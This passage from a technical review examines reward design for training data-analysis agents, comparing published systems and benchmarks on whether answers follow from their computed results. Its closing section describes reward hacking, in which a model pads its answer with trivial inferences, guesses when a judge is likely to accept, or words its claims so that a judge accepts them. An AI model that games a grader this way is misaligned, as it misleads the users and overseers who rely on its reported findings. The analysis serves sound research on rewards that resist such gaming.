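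Whenever three rollouts in a group of four tie and the fourth scores lower, the three get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73, however large the gap, because standardising removes the scale. The appendix's weights give 0.80 for A, B and D and 0.37 for C, so the advantages are the same. If four rollouts were equally good but one had a single line of code that failed and was then corrected, that rollout would also get −1.73. The weights affect training only through the order of the rollouts' scores and the relative distances between them.

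The judge identifies C's faulty inference, but training applies C's negative advantage to everything the model wrote in that rollout, including the accurate comparison of rates. A makes the same comparison and has a positive advantage, which partly offsets the penalty on it. Over many groups, the faulty inference should therefore become rarer while the comparison remains, but this takes more examples than penalizing only the faulty step would.

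### Results from VeriGraph

Jin and colleagues trained VeriGraph's model with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, before the final stage of reinforcement learning. They did this because untrained models seldom produce a valid graph, so most of their rollouts would end before a judge had anything to grade. To create the examples, they ran a larger model, Qwen3-32B, inside the system and kept the complete rollouts that were well formed and reached an acceptable answer. They trained Qwen3-8B first on single steps from these rollouts and then on the complete ones. For reinforcement learning, they selected questions that the fine-tuned model solved in 10% to 80% of attempts and sampled eight rollouts for each.

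They measured an overall score and a *grounding rate*. The overall score averages results on four benchmarks, with the marks for research reports converted to a scale of 100. The grounding rate is the share of factual claims in the final answers that a judge model labels as supported by the evidence the system provides.

| Training | Overall score | Grounding rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with a code tool, before this training | 62.35 | 59.52 |
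| Full training | 73.68 | 87.61 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 70.42 | 85.29 |
| Reinforcement learning on the final mark only | 65.35 | 76.46 |
| Without fine-tuning on complete rollouts | 37.78 | 95.01 |

Most of the improvement came before training with the reward began. Fine-tuning and the graph format together raised the grounding rate by 25.8 points and the overall score by 8.1 points. Reinforcement learning then added 2.3 points to the grounding rate and 3.3 to the overall score. The table gives no margins of error, so it is hard to say how reliable these last gains are.

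Training on the final mark alone lowered the model's overall score by 5.1 points and its grounding score by 8.8, compared with no reinforcement learning. The larger losses were on TableBench, a set of questions about single tables, where the score fell from 71.85 to 64.62, and on research reports, where the content score fell from 3.12 to 2.15 out of 5. The score fell by only about one point on InfiAgent-DABench, whose answers are short and closed, and rose by three on DSBench, which uses several tables per task.

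The experiment doesn't establish that the inference verdicts made the difference. The full reward adds two terms to the final mark, the inference verdicts and the share of code that runs, and no run leaves out the inference term alone. The share of code that runs might therefore account for much of the benefit. Jin and colleagues attribute the poor result of training on the final mark alone to length. Every word of a rollout receives the same advantage, so among correct rollouts the longer ones have more influence on the update, and the model drifts towards long, redundant derivations. This problem comes from how training applies the reward, and it could affect any reward that lacks a counterweight. The researchers also mention that their quick ablation scripts sampled four rollouts per question instead of eight. If the run with the final mark alone used one of these scripts, smaller groups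 may explain part of its poor result.

In the last row of the table, the model trained without practice on complete rollouts supported 95% of the claims it made, but its score fell from 85.99 to 26.46 on InfiAgent-DABench and from 73.58 to 6.22 on TableBench. It did slightly better than the fully trained model only on DSBench (69.63 against 66.43). The grounding rate counts only the claims that appear in an answer, so a model can raise it by claiming little. A developer who trained on the link check alone would risk producing a model with a high grounding rate and low benchmark scores.

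The grounding rate also depends on model-written text. For VeriGraph, the judge receives the claims in the graph as evidence, not the code or the data. A sentence in the final answer can therefore count as supported because it agrees with an earlier claim by the same model, even if that claim misdescribes a value. For the agents without a graph, the judge receives the reasoning, code and outputs, so the grounding rates of GPT-5.4 (78.52) and Claude Opus 4.5 (73.57) with a code tool are not strictly comparable with VeriGraph's 87.61.

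Judge models also graded the answers on the benchmarks. The researchers had a second model repeat several kinds of judgement, on 50 examples each, and report in an appendix that the two models mostly agreed about both final answers and single inferences. This makes it less likely that the results depend on one judge's quirks, but it doesn't show how often the judges were right.

The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model. The same recipe produced an overall score of 68.28 with a 4-billion-parameter model and 75.52 with a 14-billion-parameter one, but the researchers did not test it on models near the current frontier. VeriGraph does worst on the benchmark closest to open-ended analysis. Its research reports scored 3.31 for content, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the same kind of task and a code tool, scored 4.55. The researchers attribute this to the judge's preference for flowing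 prose over answers assembled from a list of claims. That explanation is plausible for the separate format score, but less so for the content score.

### Rewards that measure something else

Qiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents*, trained a family of models called DataMind with a looser kind of answer matching. Many of their questions call for a description instead of a number, so GPT-4o-mini decides whether the model's answer agrees with the reference. A match earns a reward that depends on the answer's length $l$ in tokens (word fragments):

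$$R=\begin{cases}1 & l\le 256\\ 1-\dfrac{l}{2048} & 256<l\le 1024\\ 0.5 & l>1024.\end{cases}$$

A wrong answer earns 0, or −0.1 if its format is wrong too. The length factor discourages the model from writing so much that some of it is bound to match.

This reward gives the churn answers the same advantages as hash matching when the reference is "contract type", but it can rank them in the wrong order when the reference is "support calls". For example, A scores about 0.80 if it takes 400 tokens to explain its measure and its limits, while C scores 1 if it makes its promise in 200 tokens. The judge compares conclusions only with the reference, so the reward doesn't test whether a conclusion follows from the computation.

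To produce the reference answers, Qiao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 attempt each question three times, and kept the question only if a judge found that the answers agreed. They recognised that this favours easy questions. For types of question on which the attempts often disagreed, they wrote more detailed instructions for the analysis, and they also gave the model the judge's comments and let it try again. Both steps help more questions pass the filter by steering the attempts towards one conclusion, even where the attempts disagreed because of defensible differences in method.

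Their experiments support the view that much of the model's performance comes from imitation. Fine-tuning alone brought the 7-billion-parameter model to an average of 62.5% across three benchmarks. Adding reinforcement learning afterwards gave 63.4%, and mixing the two throughout training gave 68.1%. When the researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning alone, the reward declined almost steadily. They also graded the finished models with a second judge, whose scores correlated with the first judge's at 0.96. The models had evidently not just learned the preferences of GPT-4o-mini, although both judges used the same criterion, whether an answer matched the reference.

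*TableGPT-R1* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses different checks for different tasks. Programs grade database queries, mathematics and table questions with stored answers. For open-ended questions, a stronger model writes a list of criteria in advance, and a trained reward model scores the response against them. Explicit criteria make the scores more consistent than a general request to rate quality.

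Such a list could include a criterion about the link between result and conclusion, such as requiring every causal statement to have a design that supports it. C would fail that criterion. But someone writing the criteria before the rollout doesn't know what it will compute, so they can't specify which figures a particular conclusion should rest on. The reward model receives only the criteria and the response. Without the computed results, it can judge only whether the response sounds supported. Yang and colleagues describe no separate test of the step from result to conclusion.

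They also reward intermediate steps: +0.1 for code that runs, −0.1 for code that fails and −0.2 for calling the wrong tool. VeriGraph averages its scores for running code, but here the program adds up the step rewards, so longer rollouts can collect more. If the final mark runs from 0 to 1, ten successful steps earn as much as a perfect answer. Penalties for length and repetition limit this. The researchers also penalize the model for drawing a chart when the question doesn't need one, to stop it from drawing charts just to earn reward. On InfiAgent-DABench, the finished model scored 80.5%, compared with 56.8% for the model it started from. The evaluation compares only complete models, so it can't show whether any of this gain came from the criteria or the step rewards.

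*Sports Agent* takes its three verdicts on open-ended questions from a judge that reads the database queries and their results in order. The judge rates their coverage of the question, validity and efficiency, then decides whether the task is resolved. A missing condition, a filter that changes the result or an approximate substitute for the requested measure counts as a failure. The judge doesn't score the final written answer.

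On the churn question, this is almost the reverse of VeriGraph's inference term. C's query is the same as A's, so C passes. D's query counts calls made to cancel, and a judge that catches this would fail D in all three votes. The table shows the resulting advantages, assuming the judge accepts both A's measure and B's.

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching, "contract type" stored | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
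| Hash matching, "support calls" stored | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| VeriGraph's three terms | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Votes on the queries | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Reinforcement learning raised the *Sports Agent* model's accuracy on its hard sports questions from 70.7% to 74.0%. The training mixed open-ended questions with ones that have a reference query, so it's unclear from this result how much the votes contributed.

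A more general method is *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, who tested it in medicine and science. Every question has its own list of criteria with weights, and a judge decides which ones a response meets. In the explicit version, the reward is the weighted share:

$$R=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. In the other version, the judge reads all the criteria and gives a single overall score. As in TableGPT-R1, the link counts only if someone writes a criterion for it and gives the judge the results it needs.

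| System | Main source of the reward | How the parts combine | Tests the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Running code, verdicts on inferences, a mark for the answer | Weighted sum | Yes, for recorded inferences |
| Qiao and colleagues | Agreement with a reference answer | Match multiplied by a length factor | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Rules, or criteria written in advance | Sum over all steps | Only if a criterion asks for it |
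| *Sports Agent* | Matching query results, or votes on the queries | Multiplied by a format check | No |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | Criteria written for each question | Weighted average | Only if a criterion asks for it |

### Sums and gates

When a reward adds up several terms, a rollout can offset a failure in one term by doing better in another. For example, a rubric for the churn question might give three points for naming a factor, two for stating the measure, two for quoting figures and three for making no unsupported causal claim. C fails only the last criterion and scores 0.7. An honest but terse answer that names a factor without stating the measure or quoting figures scores 0.6. Training would reinforce C more strongly, although its promise is the only statement in either answer that could seriously mislead the manager.

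VeriGraph's reward allows the same trade when a rollout contains several inferences. For example, a cautious answer might make four sound inferences, while a bolder one makes three sound inferences and one unsupported one. All the code runs in both. The judge finds the cautious answer somewhat obvious and gives it 2 out of 3 for depth, but gives the bolder one 3.

| Way of combining the scores | Cautious answer | Bold answer |
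|---|---|---|
| Plain sum from the main text (unsound inference −0.5) | 2.67 | 2.63 |
| Weighted sum from the appendix (unsound inference −1, limit 0.80) | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Judge's mark multiplied by the share of sound inferences | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Judge's mark, but only if every inference is sound | 0.67 | 0 |

The cautious answer scores slightly higher under the plain sum, but the bold one scores slightly higher under the weighted sum. There, one extra mark for depth adds about 0.12, while one bad inference in four subtracts only 0.075. Because the verdicts are averaged, adding easy inferences would reduce that penalty further. In a group of eight with four answers of each type, the 0.02 gap would be enough to give every bold answer an advantage of +1 and every cautious answer −1.

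The last row is a *gate*, a condition that a rollout must meet before anything else counts, so depth can't compensate for the leap. As the third row shows, a multiplier acts as a gate only if it drops to zero, or close to it, when the condition fails. Several of these systems already use gates for simpler conditions. In DataMind, a short answer earns nothing unless it is also correct. *Sports Agent* multiplies a positive reward by zero if the model's messages break the required format. For two-stage tasks, it awards 0.7 for the first stage and 0.3 for the second, but counts the second only if the first succeeded. VeriGraph gives no mark for an answer that the model never submitted.

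A gate on the link is riskier than a gate on format because it relies on a judge model. If the judge independently rejected 5% of sound claims, a sound answer with five claims would have a 23% chance of receiving no reward. If the link score were added to the other scores instead, the same mistake would remove only part of the reward.

Gates also leave little to learn from at the start of training. Suppose each of the five claims in a model's answer has a 60% chance of being sound. Only about 8% of its answers would pass the gate, and about half of the groups of eight would contain no passing answer and so have no effect on the model. A sum would still distinguish an answer with one bad claim from an answer with four.

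One possible compromise is to keep the sum but cap the total whenever a claim fails, for instance at half of the maximum. Faulty answers can still receive different scores below the cap, but none can outscore a sound answer that scores above it. Another option is to gate only on checks that a program decides, such as whether a number in the answer matches a computed value, and leave the judge's verdicts in the sum. A developer could also start with a sum and introduce the gate once most groups contain a few answers that pass. These variants have not been tested on the link between computation and conclusion in any of the systems described here.

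Gates can also combine checks that catch different faults. If a rollout had to pass one check on its inferences and another on its queries, A and B would earn 1, while C would fail the first check and D the second. The advantages would be +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. Of the example gradings, only this one separates both sound answers from both faulty ones. It works only if the judge reads the code closely enough to notice which calls D counted.

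## Whether an answer that follows from its own results is correct

Answer D passes the link check although its table is wrong, and VeriGraph's reward treats it like the sound answers A and B. This matters because *SCIRIGOR* (Liu et al., September 2026) found that such answers are common. Agents' claims in that study agreed with their own results about equally often whether those results were right or wrong.

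### The argument for the reward

The case for rewarding the link has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A good answer to an analytical question follows from what the model computed.
2. A grader can check whether an answer follows from the computation without a reference answer.
3. Therefore, rewarding answers that follow from their computation trains a model to give good answers.

The first premise is true if "good" means more than "correct". An agent can state a correct figure that its own results contradict, as in the food-delivery example, but a user then has no sound reason to rely on it. The second premise is roughly true, although the grader needs to know the question and where the data came from, and judge models make mistakes.

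The conclusion still doesn't follow. Under the first premise, the link is necessary, so an answer without it can't be good. The conclusion requires the link to be nearly sufficient, so that most answers with it are good. D has the link but is bad, because its code counted calls made to cancel as support calls.

If every answer that fails the check is bad, discouraging those answers removes some bad ones. How much this helps depends on how many answers fail the check, and on whether answers with wrong results fail it more often than answers with right results.

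### Right and wrong results in SCIRIGOR

The benchmark has 100 cases from 27 published articles, in six domains from economics to physics. For each case, an agent receives a question, the data and a description of the study, and must submit code, a file of numerical results, a chart and a list of separate claims. Liu and colleagues accepted a case only if the original authors' code reproduced the published figure in two clean runs. This gave them a standard for judging the agent's results, which graders of open-ended analysis usually lack.

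To allow for different methods, they approved alternative paths from the data to each claim before testing any agents. The program scores every item on a path from 0 to 1. A path is only as good as its weakest item, and a claim gets the score of its best path:

$$S_{\text{comp}}(c)=\max_{p\in P(c)}\ \min_{z\in p}\ s(z).$$

Here $P(c)$ is the set of approved computational paths for claim $c$, and $s(z)$ is the score of item $z$. For example, if one path has scores of 1, 0.4 and 1 and another has 0.9, 0.8 and 1, the claim's computational path score is 0.8. Taking the minimum prevents a well-worded sentence from making up for a faulty filter. The program scores the path through the chart in the same way, and the claim's final score is the lowest of the two path scores and a score for the claim itself.

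The benchmark also measures result fidelity and result–claim consistency separately. Result fidelity compares the agent's results, including the quantity, type of method, value and uncertainty, with an independent recalculation. Result–claim consistency compares the agent's claims with its own results, so it is the benchmark's closest measure to the link check.

Liu and colleagues tested 11 configurations, each a model or a model at a particular level of reasoning effort. The best one fully supported every required claim in only 18% of cases. Agreement between claims and results often diverged from result fidelity. With GPT-5.6 at low effort, claims agreed with results 97.9% of the time, but result fidelity was only 47.2%.

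Ten configurations completed all 100 cases, and the code executed successfully in 718 of the 1,000 runs. Of these, 49.3% failed on result fidelity and 8.6% failed on result–claim consistency. Claims agreed with the agent's results in 91.8% of the runs with faithful results and 91.0% of the runs with unfaithful results.

Most of the 936 runs that fell short of full support went wrong well before the agent wrote its conclusion. Of these runs, 48.2% first failed when the agent selected or transformed the data, as D did. Another 30.1% failed to execute or to supply the required files, and 11.9% first failed in computing the result. The remaining 9.8% first failed in the chart, the claims or the provenance record.

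### What a passed check says about the results

The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Claims agree with results | Claims disagree with results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful results | 334 | 30 | 364 |
| Unfaithful results | 322 | 32 | 354 |
| All executed runs | 656 | 62 | 718 |

Before checking the claims, a grader who picks one of these runs at random has a 50.7% chance of picking one with faithful results. Let $F$ mean that the results are faithful and $L$ that the claims agree with them. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the results are faithful once the run has passed:

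$$P(F\mid L)=\frac{0.918\times0.507}{0.918\times0.507+0.910\times0.493}\approx0.509.$$

The result was faithful in 50.9% of the runs that passed the check, only slightly more than the 50.7% across all runs. Among the runs that failed the check, it was faithful in 48.4% (30 of 62).

Because of chance, the observed relationship could be somewhat weaker than the true one. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about −3 to +5 percentage points for the difference between the two pass rates. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the ten configurations attempted the same cases and some cases come from the same article. But even with a five-point difference, passing would raise the chance of a faithful result only to about 52%.

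A training signal based on this check would be equally weak. Suppose a developer gave a reward of 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise, then standardised the rewards over a large group of such runs. The average advantage would be about +0.014 for runs with faithful results and about −0.014 for the others. If the reward instead depended on whether the results were faithful, the averages would be about +0.99 and −1.01.

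The check still helps by removing runs whose claims disagree with their own results. Of the 718 executed runs, 334 (46.5%) had both faithful results and claims that agreed with them. Removing the 62 runs whose claims disagreed raises that share to 50.9%. If training corrected every such disagreement without changing any results, the share among all executed runs would rise to 50.7%, and raising it further would require the agents to compute better results. Fewer runs would have full support, because the benchmark also requires sound data preparation and a chart that supports the claims.

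### Training, overstatement and unlisted methods

Liu and colleagues tested existing models, not models trained on a link reward. Such training might indirectly improve a model's results, because a model that has to justify each inference might check its table more closely and detect an impossible count. VeriGraph's benchmark scores did improve with such training, but the other terms in its reward may explain the gain.

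Training could also make the check less informative about whether results are correct. If the model learned to make its claims always agree with its results, right and wrong results would all pass. A pass would then be no evidence that a result is right, although the claims would have improved.

The check should be more useful where models often overstate or invent findings. The agents in *SCIRIGOR* submitted claims as structured records with a results file, which probably left less room for overstatement than a free-form report. In the SouthState task from *VADE*, where a bank's allowance for credit losses rose more slowly than its loans, all six models correctly concluded that the increase didn't show riskier lending. But each added another claim, and three attributed the change to acquisitions, which the sources did not support. A link check could catch such additions even when the main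 conclusion is right.

Suppose half of all answers overstated their findings, regardless of whether the results were right. At the *SCIRIGOR* rate of faithful results, only about 25% of answers would have both right results and sound claims. Among answers that passed a perfect link check, about 51% would. The check would double the share of such answers, but answers that passed would be no more likely to have right results than answers that failed.

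A pass is good evidence that the results are right only if wrong results lead to claims that fail the check more often than right results do. This could happen if a model's code fails and the model invents the missing figure. If only 60% of the runs with unfaithful results passed, and the pass rate for runs with faithful results stayed at 91.8%, a pass would raise the chance that a run's results are faithful from 50.7% to about 61%.

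The consistency measure may also be more lenient than a strict link check. Liu and colleagues separately score the scope, strength and causal wording of the claims, and 47.9% of the executed runs failed on this score. The score compares the claims with the original study's findings, so wrong figures lower it too. It is unclear how many of the failures were overstatements that a strict link check would catch.

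Another objection is that the benchmark could label a sound analysis "unfaithful" because nobody had approved its method in advance. The benchmark sends methods outside the approved list to experts, adds any they accept, and scores the run again. This reduces the problem, provided experts review enough of the unlisted methods and recognise the sound ones.

Even many such mistakes would change the calculation very little. Suppose that half of the 354 runs with unfaithful results had actually used sound methods, and that their claims agreed with the results at the usual 91.8%. The other half would then pass at a rate of about 90.1%. Sound results would make up 75.3% of all results, rather than 50.7%, but still only 75.7% of those that pass the check. So this objection is a good reason to doubt that agents get half their results wrong, but it doesn't make the link check much better at identifying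 which results are wrong.

A more serious limitation for open-ended analysis is that every case in *SCIRIGOR* concerns one published figure or part of one. A question like "what matters most for churn?" leaves the analyst to choose what to measure, so more kinds of result could be right. The benchmark shows that an agent can reason consistently from a wrong table, but the 49.3% failure rate on its cases may not apply to such questions.

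### Experts' choices of variables and methods

Since many errors start with the choice and preparation of data, a developer could check those decisions directly. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *BLADE*, did this for 12 data sets and research questions, including the football study of skin tone and red cards. They recruited 11 experienced analysts, who worked independently and recorded every decision. The analysts then judged one another's decisions, along with others proposed by GPT-4, and met to settle ambiguities. The final set contains 536 decisions of three kinds:

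- Which concepts matter, such as a player's physical build.
- How to turn the data into measures of those concepts, for example by calculating body-mass index from height and weight.
- Which statistical model to use, and which variables to include in it.

The grader has to recognise the same decision in different code, so GPT-4o breaks each data-preparation script into small steps, and a program records which columns each step uses and changes. Two scripts that do the same independent steps in a different order match, and a script that computes an intermediate column correctly gets credit for the steps before it. Two of the researchers reviewed 615 outputs from the parts of the grader that use a language model and judged between 92% and 97% correct, depending on the part.

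For the churn question, analysts could approve both the difference in rates and the number of departures, and reject including calls made to cancel. A and B would then pass, and D would fail. C would also pass, because *BLADE* does not score what an agent concludes from its results. A developer would therefore still need the link check.

The main difficulty is that the experts' list of analysis choices may be incomplete. Over ten attempts, the language models of 2024 covered less than 13% of the experts' statistical models and less than 27% of their data transformations. Most of the language models' choices of statistical model and variables did not match the list. Gu and colleagues found that many of the analyses were too basic, but some mismatches could still be defensible choices that the experts hadn't considered, and a reward for matching the list would penalize them.

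The analysts didn't always accept each other's choices either. Their agreement was 75% for one another's transformations and 80% for the choice of concepts, but only 27% and 13% for GPT-4's suggestions, so experts still need to review what a model adds to the list.

The multiple-choice questions in *BLADE* treat a decision as justifiable only if all the experts accepted it and as unjustifiable only if most rejected it. They leave out the decisions in between. A more cautious training reward could likewise penalize only the decisions that most experts rejected. It would penalize D if the experts had considered calls made to cancel, but it would not penalize a sound method that they hadn't listed.

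### Separate scores for method

A judge model can instead assess an analysis against a single example solution. *DSAEval* (2026) does this for 641 problems on 285 data sets. GPT-5 and Grok-4 wrote the example solutions from public notebooks and textbooks, and human experts helped reject about three quarters of the candidate problems. For each answer, judge models give separate scores for reasoning, code and the final result, and the total is

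$$S=0.3\,S_{\text{reason}}+0.3\,S_{\text{code}}+0.4\,S_{\text{result}}.$$

The reasoning score covers whether the method suits the problem, regardless of whether the final number is accurate. The judge may also accept a solution that differs from the example if its method is valid or better. This makes the example solution more flexible than a reference answer, so A and B could both score well even if the example used only one of their measures.

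To test the judges, the researchers had three doctoral candidates score all 641 answers from one agent. The average of two judge models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.89 for final results, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.76 for code. The researchers had already excluded a third judge because its scores were much further from the human ones. Judge models can therefore score method separately with fair reliability, but they matched the human scores less closely on reasoning and code, which matter most for a case like D.

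The separate scores also ranked the 13 agents in nearly the same order. The ranking by reasoning alone had a rank correlation of 0.995 with the ranking by total score. This may be because good agents do well on every part, or because a judge that gives one part of an answer a high score also scores the other parts more generously. Training depends on distinguishing several answers to the same question, which can be harder than ranking agents.

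The total is a sum, so D would still get 70% if a judge found its faulty count and gave its code zero, but gave full marks for reasoning and result. To mark the result down as well, the judge would have to recognise that the faulty count makes it wrong.

### Rewards for individual steps

A process reward scores individual steps instead of only the final answer, so it can penalize a mistake where it occurs. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) focuses on *silent errors*, where the code runs normally but produces a wrong result. In one example, an agent was asked to map the land within 5.5 km of proposed roads. It reported that it had drawn this zone and saved the image, but the zone was missing from the map. An existing step-scoring model accepted the step because nothing in the output signalled an error.

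Existing scoring models also made the opposite mistake. An agent that hasn't yet read a file's column names may guess one, get an error message and then look up the right name. These models often gave such steps very low scores even when the agent later reached the correct answer.

Qiu and colleagues built DataPRM, a 4-billion-parameter model, to avoid both mistakes. It can run its own code on the data before scoring a step and query documents and images through other models. It gives 1 to a sound step, 0.5 to a correctable mistake that reveals something useful, and 0 to an error that ruins the analysis. For the churn question, if the file recorded the reasons for the calls, DataPRM could inspect them and detect that D had included cancellations.

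To create the training data, the researchers sampled four attempts at each question and kept the question only if the final answers were not all the same. This reverses the agreement filters that many developers use to choose reference answers. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored the steps using error categories that people had checked. In a manual check of 100 scores, 86% were correct. Attempts can also disagree because they used different but defensible methods, so the quality of the training data depends on whether the scoring model accepts those methods.

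DataPRM modestly improved the choice among finished attempts. On DABStep, a benchmark of multi-step data questions, choosing the best of 16 attempts with DataPRM gave 40.9% correct answers, compared with 38.0% for a majority vote and 39.8% when the much larger model that produced the attempts scored them. An existing step-scoring model with 72 billion parameters reached only 29.1%. Code execution, repeated checks and the middle score together added two points to DataPRM's result, since a version without them reached 38.9%.

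For reinforcement learning, Qiu and colleagues combined the step scores with a reward for the final answer:

$$R=0.5\,o+0.5\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t.$$

Here $o$ is the reward for the final answer, $T$ is the number of steps and $r_t$ is the score of step $t$. The training program replaces the score of the last step with $o$, so the final answer determines 60% of the reward in a five-step rollout.

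The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.73% on InfiAgent-DABench and 64.84% on TableBench. It outperformed both the same model after fine-tuning alone and a version trained only on final answers. The outputs of the version trained only on final answers became less varied, and its reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps. Including step scores kept the outputs more varied, and the reward continued to rise.

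These gains are on questions with stored answers, and the published reward would handle the churn question badly. Suppose the stored answer is "support calls" and each rollout has five steps. B names contract type, so it gets 0 for the final answer and for its last step, and its total is at most 0.4 even if its other four steps are perfect. D gets 1 for both, so its total is at least 0.6 even if DataPRM gives its other four steps zero. A developer would have to remove or replace the final-answer term to use this reward on open-ended questions, and the experiments did not test that change.

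*SciencePRM* (Ma, 2026), a small student course project at Stanford, tried building the rules of valid method into the step scores, using gene-expression data as the test case. The rules include using a statistical test that suits the form of the data, correcting for multiple tests, and making sure that figures in the final answer match computed values. When Ma used these rules as step rewards, the model finished with a success rate of 33%, compared with 21% when the rewards checked only whether steps ran, used the data and produced output.

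Ma also trained a small model to score validity. When Ma used its scores as rewards, success peaked at 53%, close to the 56% from rewarding final answers alone, but later fell to 36% as the model being trained on them over-optimised the reward. On a separate benchmark that grades the whole analysis, models trained with step rewards scored 52%, compared with 25% for models trained on final answers. This suggests that scoring only the final answer can miss improvements in method, though the evidence is preliminary and comes from one student project in one field.

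Rules like these apply to many questions, so nobody has to write a new list for each one. But a general rule can miss a mistake that depends on what a particular column means. Ma's rules would not have caught D, since none of them covers which calls count as support calls.

### Independent reproduction

A second agent can also recompute a result without seeing the first agent's value. In *VADE*, Chen and colleagues test reference answers this way before using them. The second agent receives the objective, the selected evidence and a description of each required output, such as "the allowance as a share of loans at each date", but not the values. A third agent compares the two analyses, traces every important difference to its cause, and reopens the sources to check assumptions that both analyses might share.

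This comparison found defects in 5.9% of the candidate finance tasks and 16.2% of the candidate law tasks, which the system then repaired. Later, two reviewers with finance backgrounds examined 186 finished finance tasks and judged that 93.5% needed no substantive change. Of the 12 tasks with confirmed problems, 9 had unfair scoring rules. The tasks also went through other checks, so the high rate can't be attributed to reproduction alone.

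Fine-tuning on successful answers to 400 of the tasks raised the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's pass rate on 75 held-out tasks from 6.7% to 21.3%. It also raised the model's score on the public questions of Finance Agent Benchmark v2, an outside benchmark, from 29.6% to 51.9%. Chen and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work.

A developer could adapt the method to check a rollout's results during training. For A, the second agent would compute the difference in rates, and for B, the difference in departures. Both answers could pass without anyone deciding which factor matters most. For D, the second agent would have to start from the original call records, because using D's prepared column would reproduce the same wrong total.

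Agreement between the two agents is stronger evidence that a result is right if they rarely make the same mistake. Suppose each gets a right result 50.7% of the time, as in *SCIRIGOR*, and that whether one succeeds doesn't affect the other. Both are then right about 26% of the time and both wrong about 24%. If one in ten of the wrong pairs match, about 91% of all matching results are right. If half of them match, about 68% are. Both figures are well above the 50.9% from the link check, but agents often fail on the same difficult questions, so their mistakes wouldn't be independent.

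A second agent this unreliable would also reject about half of the right results, because it would get a different value. A third agent could investigate each disagreement, as in *VADE*, but this takes more computation. Building one finished task there took a median of 24.4 million tokens. That total includes finding the sources and writing the question, but repeating even part of the work for every rollout would use many tokens.

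### How much reference knowledge each addition needs

In principle, none of these additions requires the churn question to have a single correct answer, but each requires knowledge that the link check doesn't need. The table shows what each addition would need and how it would treat both D and a sound method that nobody had anticipated.

| Addition | Reference knowledge | Treatment of D | Treatment of an unexpected sound method |
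|---|---|---|---|
| Expert choices, as in Gu and colleagues | Approved and rejected decisions for each data set | Fails if the experts considered calls made to cancel | No credit, unless only rejected decisions lose reward |
| Method scores, as in *DSAEval* | One example solution for each question | Loses marks if the judge finds the fault | Accepted if the judge recognises it as sound |
| Step scores, as in Qiu and colleagues | Scored examples to train the step-scoring model, plus a stored answer for each question in the published version | Loses marks if the model finds the fault | Loses the final-answer reward if its conclusion differs from the stored one |
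| Reproduction, adapted from Chen and colleagues | The original data and a clear definition of each quantity, but no stored value | Fails if the second agent excludes calls made to cancel | Accepted if the second agent can carry it out correctly |

In its original form, *VADE* discards any candidate task whose sources don't support a unique answer, a stricter requirement than the last row shows. This requirement suits a question about a bank's accounts, but it would exclude the churn question. Held-out scoring needs a different kind of reference, the later outcomes that the model is meant to predict.

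For D, a developer may only need to add to the data file's description which call codes mean that a customer is cancelling. A program can then check that the analysis excludes calls with those codes. Someone who knows how the company records its calls has to identify the codes, but they don't have to decide whether support calls or contract type matters more.

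## What a model can learn to exploit

D's faulty count is an ordinary mistake, and better documentation of the call codes could prevent it. Training adds a different risk, because it reinforces any behaviour that raises the reward. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing the task better. None of the studies described here trained a model on a link check and then looked for reward hacking. Some of the weaknesses below are inferred only from how the reward is calculated, while others are supported by evidence from agents working under different prompts or from models trained on simpler rewards.

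### Padding and guessing

In the main formula for VeriGraph's reward, the inference term averages verdicts worth +1 and −0.5. A rollout with one sound and one unsound inference scores

$$\frac{1-0.5}{2}=0.25.$$

If the model adds eight trivial inferences and the judge accepts them all, the score rises to

$$\frac{9-0.5}{10}=0.85,$$

although the unsound inference is still there. Trivial inferences are easy to produce. From "55% of frequent callers left", a model can infer that more than half of them left, and then that fewer than half stayed.

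The version in the appendix offers some protection by counting an unsound inference as −1 and averaging only over the inferences that lead to the submitted claims. The model can still connect trivial inferences to its answer by listing them as premises of the last step. The average then rises from 0 to 0.8, which adds 0.12 to the reward after weighting.

Scoring an argument by its weakest step, as in *SCIRIGOR*, removes the gain from padding, because the lowest verdict is −0.5 with or without it. But this makes long, honest arguments riskier, because the judge could wrongly reject any of the extra inferences. A model could respond by merging several small steps into one broad inference that is harder to check.

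A program can also look for claims that repeat each other. One VeriGraph report, on 138,236 card payments, concludes that fraud is concentrated in particular channels, including one transaction code and credit cards. The agent treats these as independent findings in its reasoning, but the dispute rate is zero for every other code and for all other cards, so both findings describe the same disputes. Jin and colleagues note that the evidence graph exposes some repetition, because overlapping claims trace back to overlapping computations. The size of the graph is a poor sign of repetition, however. Scores fell as graphs grew, but the researchers attribute this to harder tasks rather than wordiness.

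The same formula can reward guessing. If the judge accepts an inference with probability $p$, a rollout with only that inference gets an average score of

$$p-0.5(1-p)=1.5p-0.5.$$

A rollout without inferences gets 0, so adding a guess raises the expected score whenever $p$ exceeds one third. With the appendix's penalty of 1, $p$ must exceed one half. In general, a penalty of $c$ requires $p>c/(1+c)$, so a developer who wants the model to be 90% sure before guessing would need a penalty of 9. If the rollout already contains other inferences, a guess raises the expected score only if its own expected score is above their average, so guessing helps most when the other inferences score poorly or there are none.

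Here $p$ is the chance that the judge accepts the inference, not the chance that it is sound. The judges in *VADE* passed about 25% of the items that human reviewers failed. At that rate, an unsupported inference would score −0.125 on average. If the model learned wording that raised acceptance to 40%, the average score would rise to +0.10.

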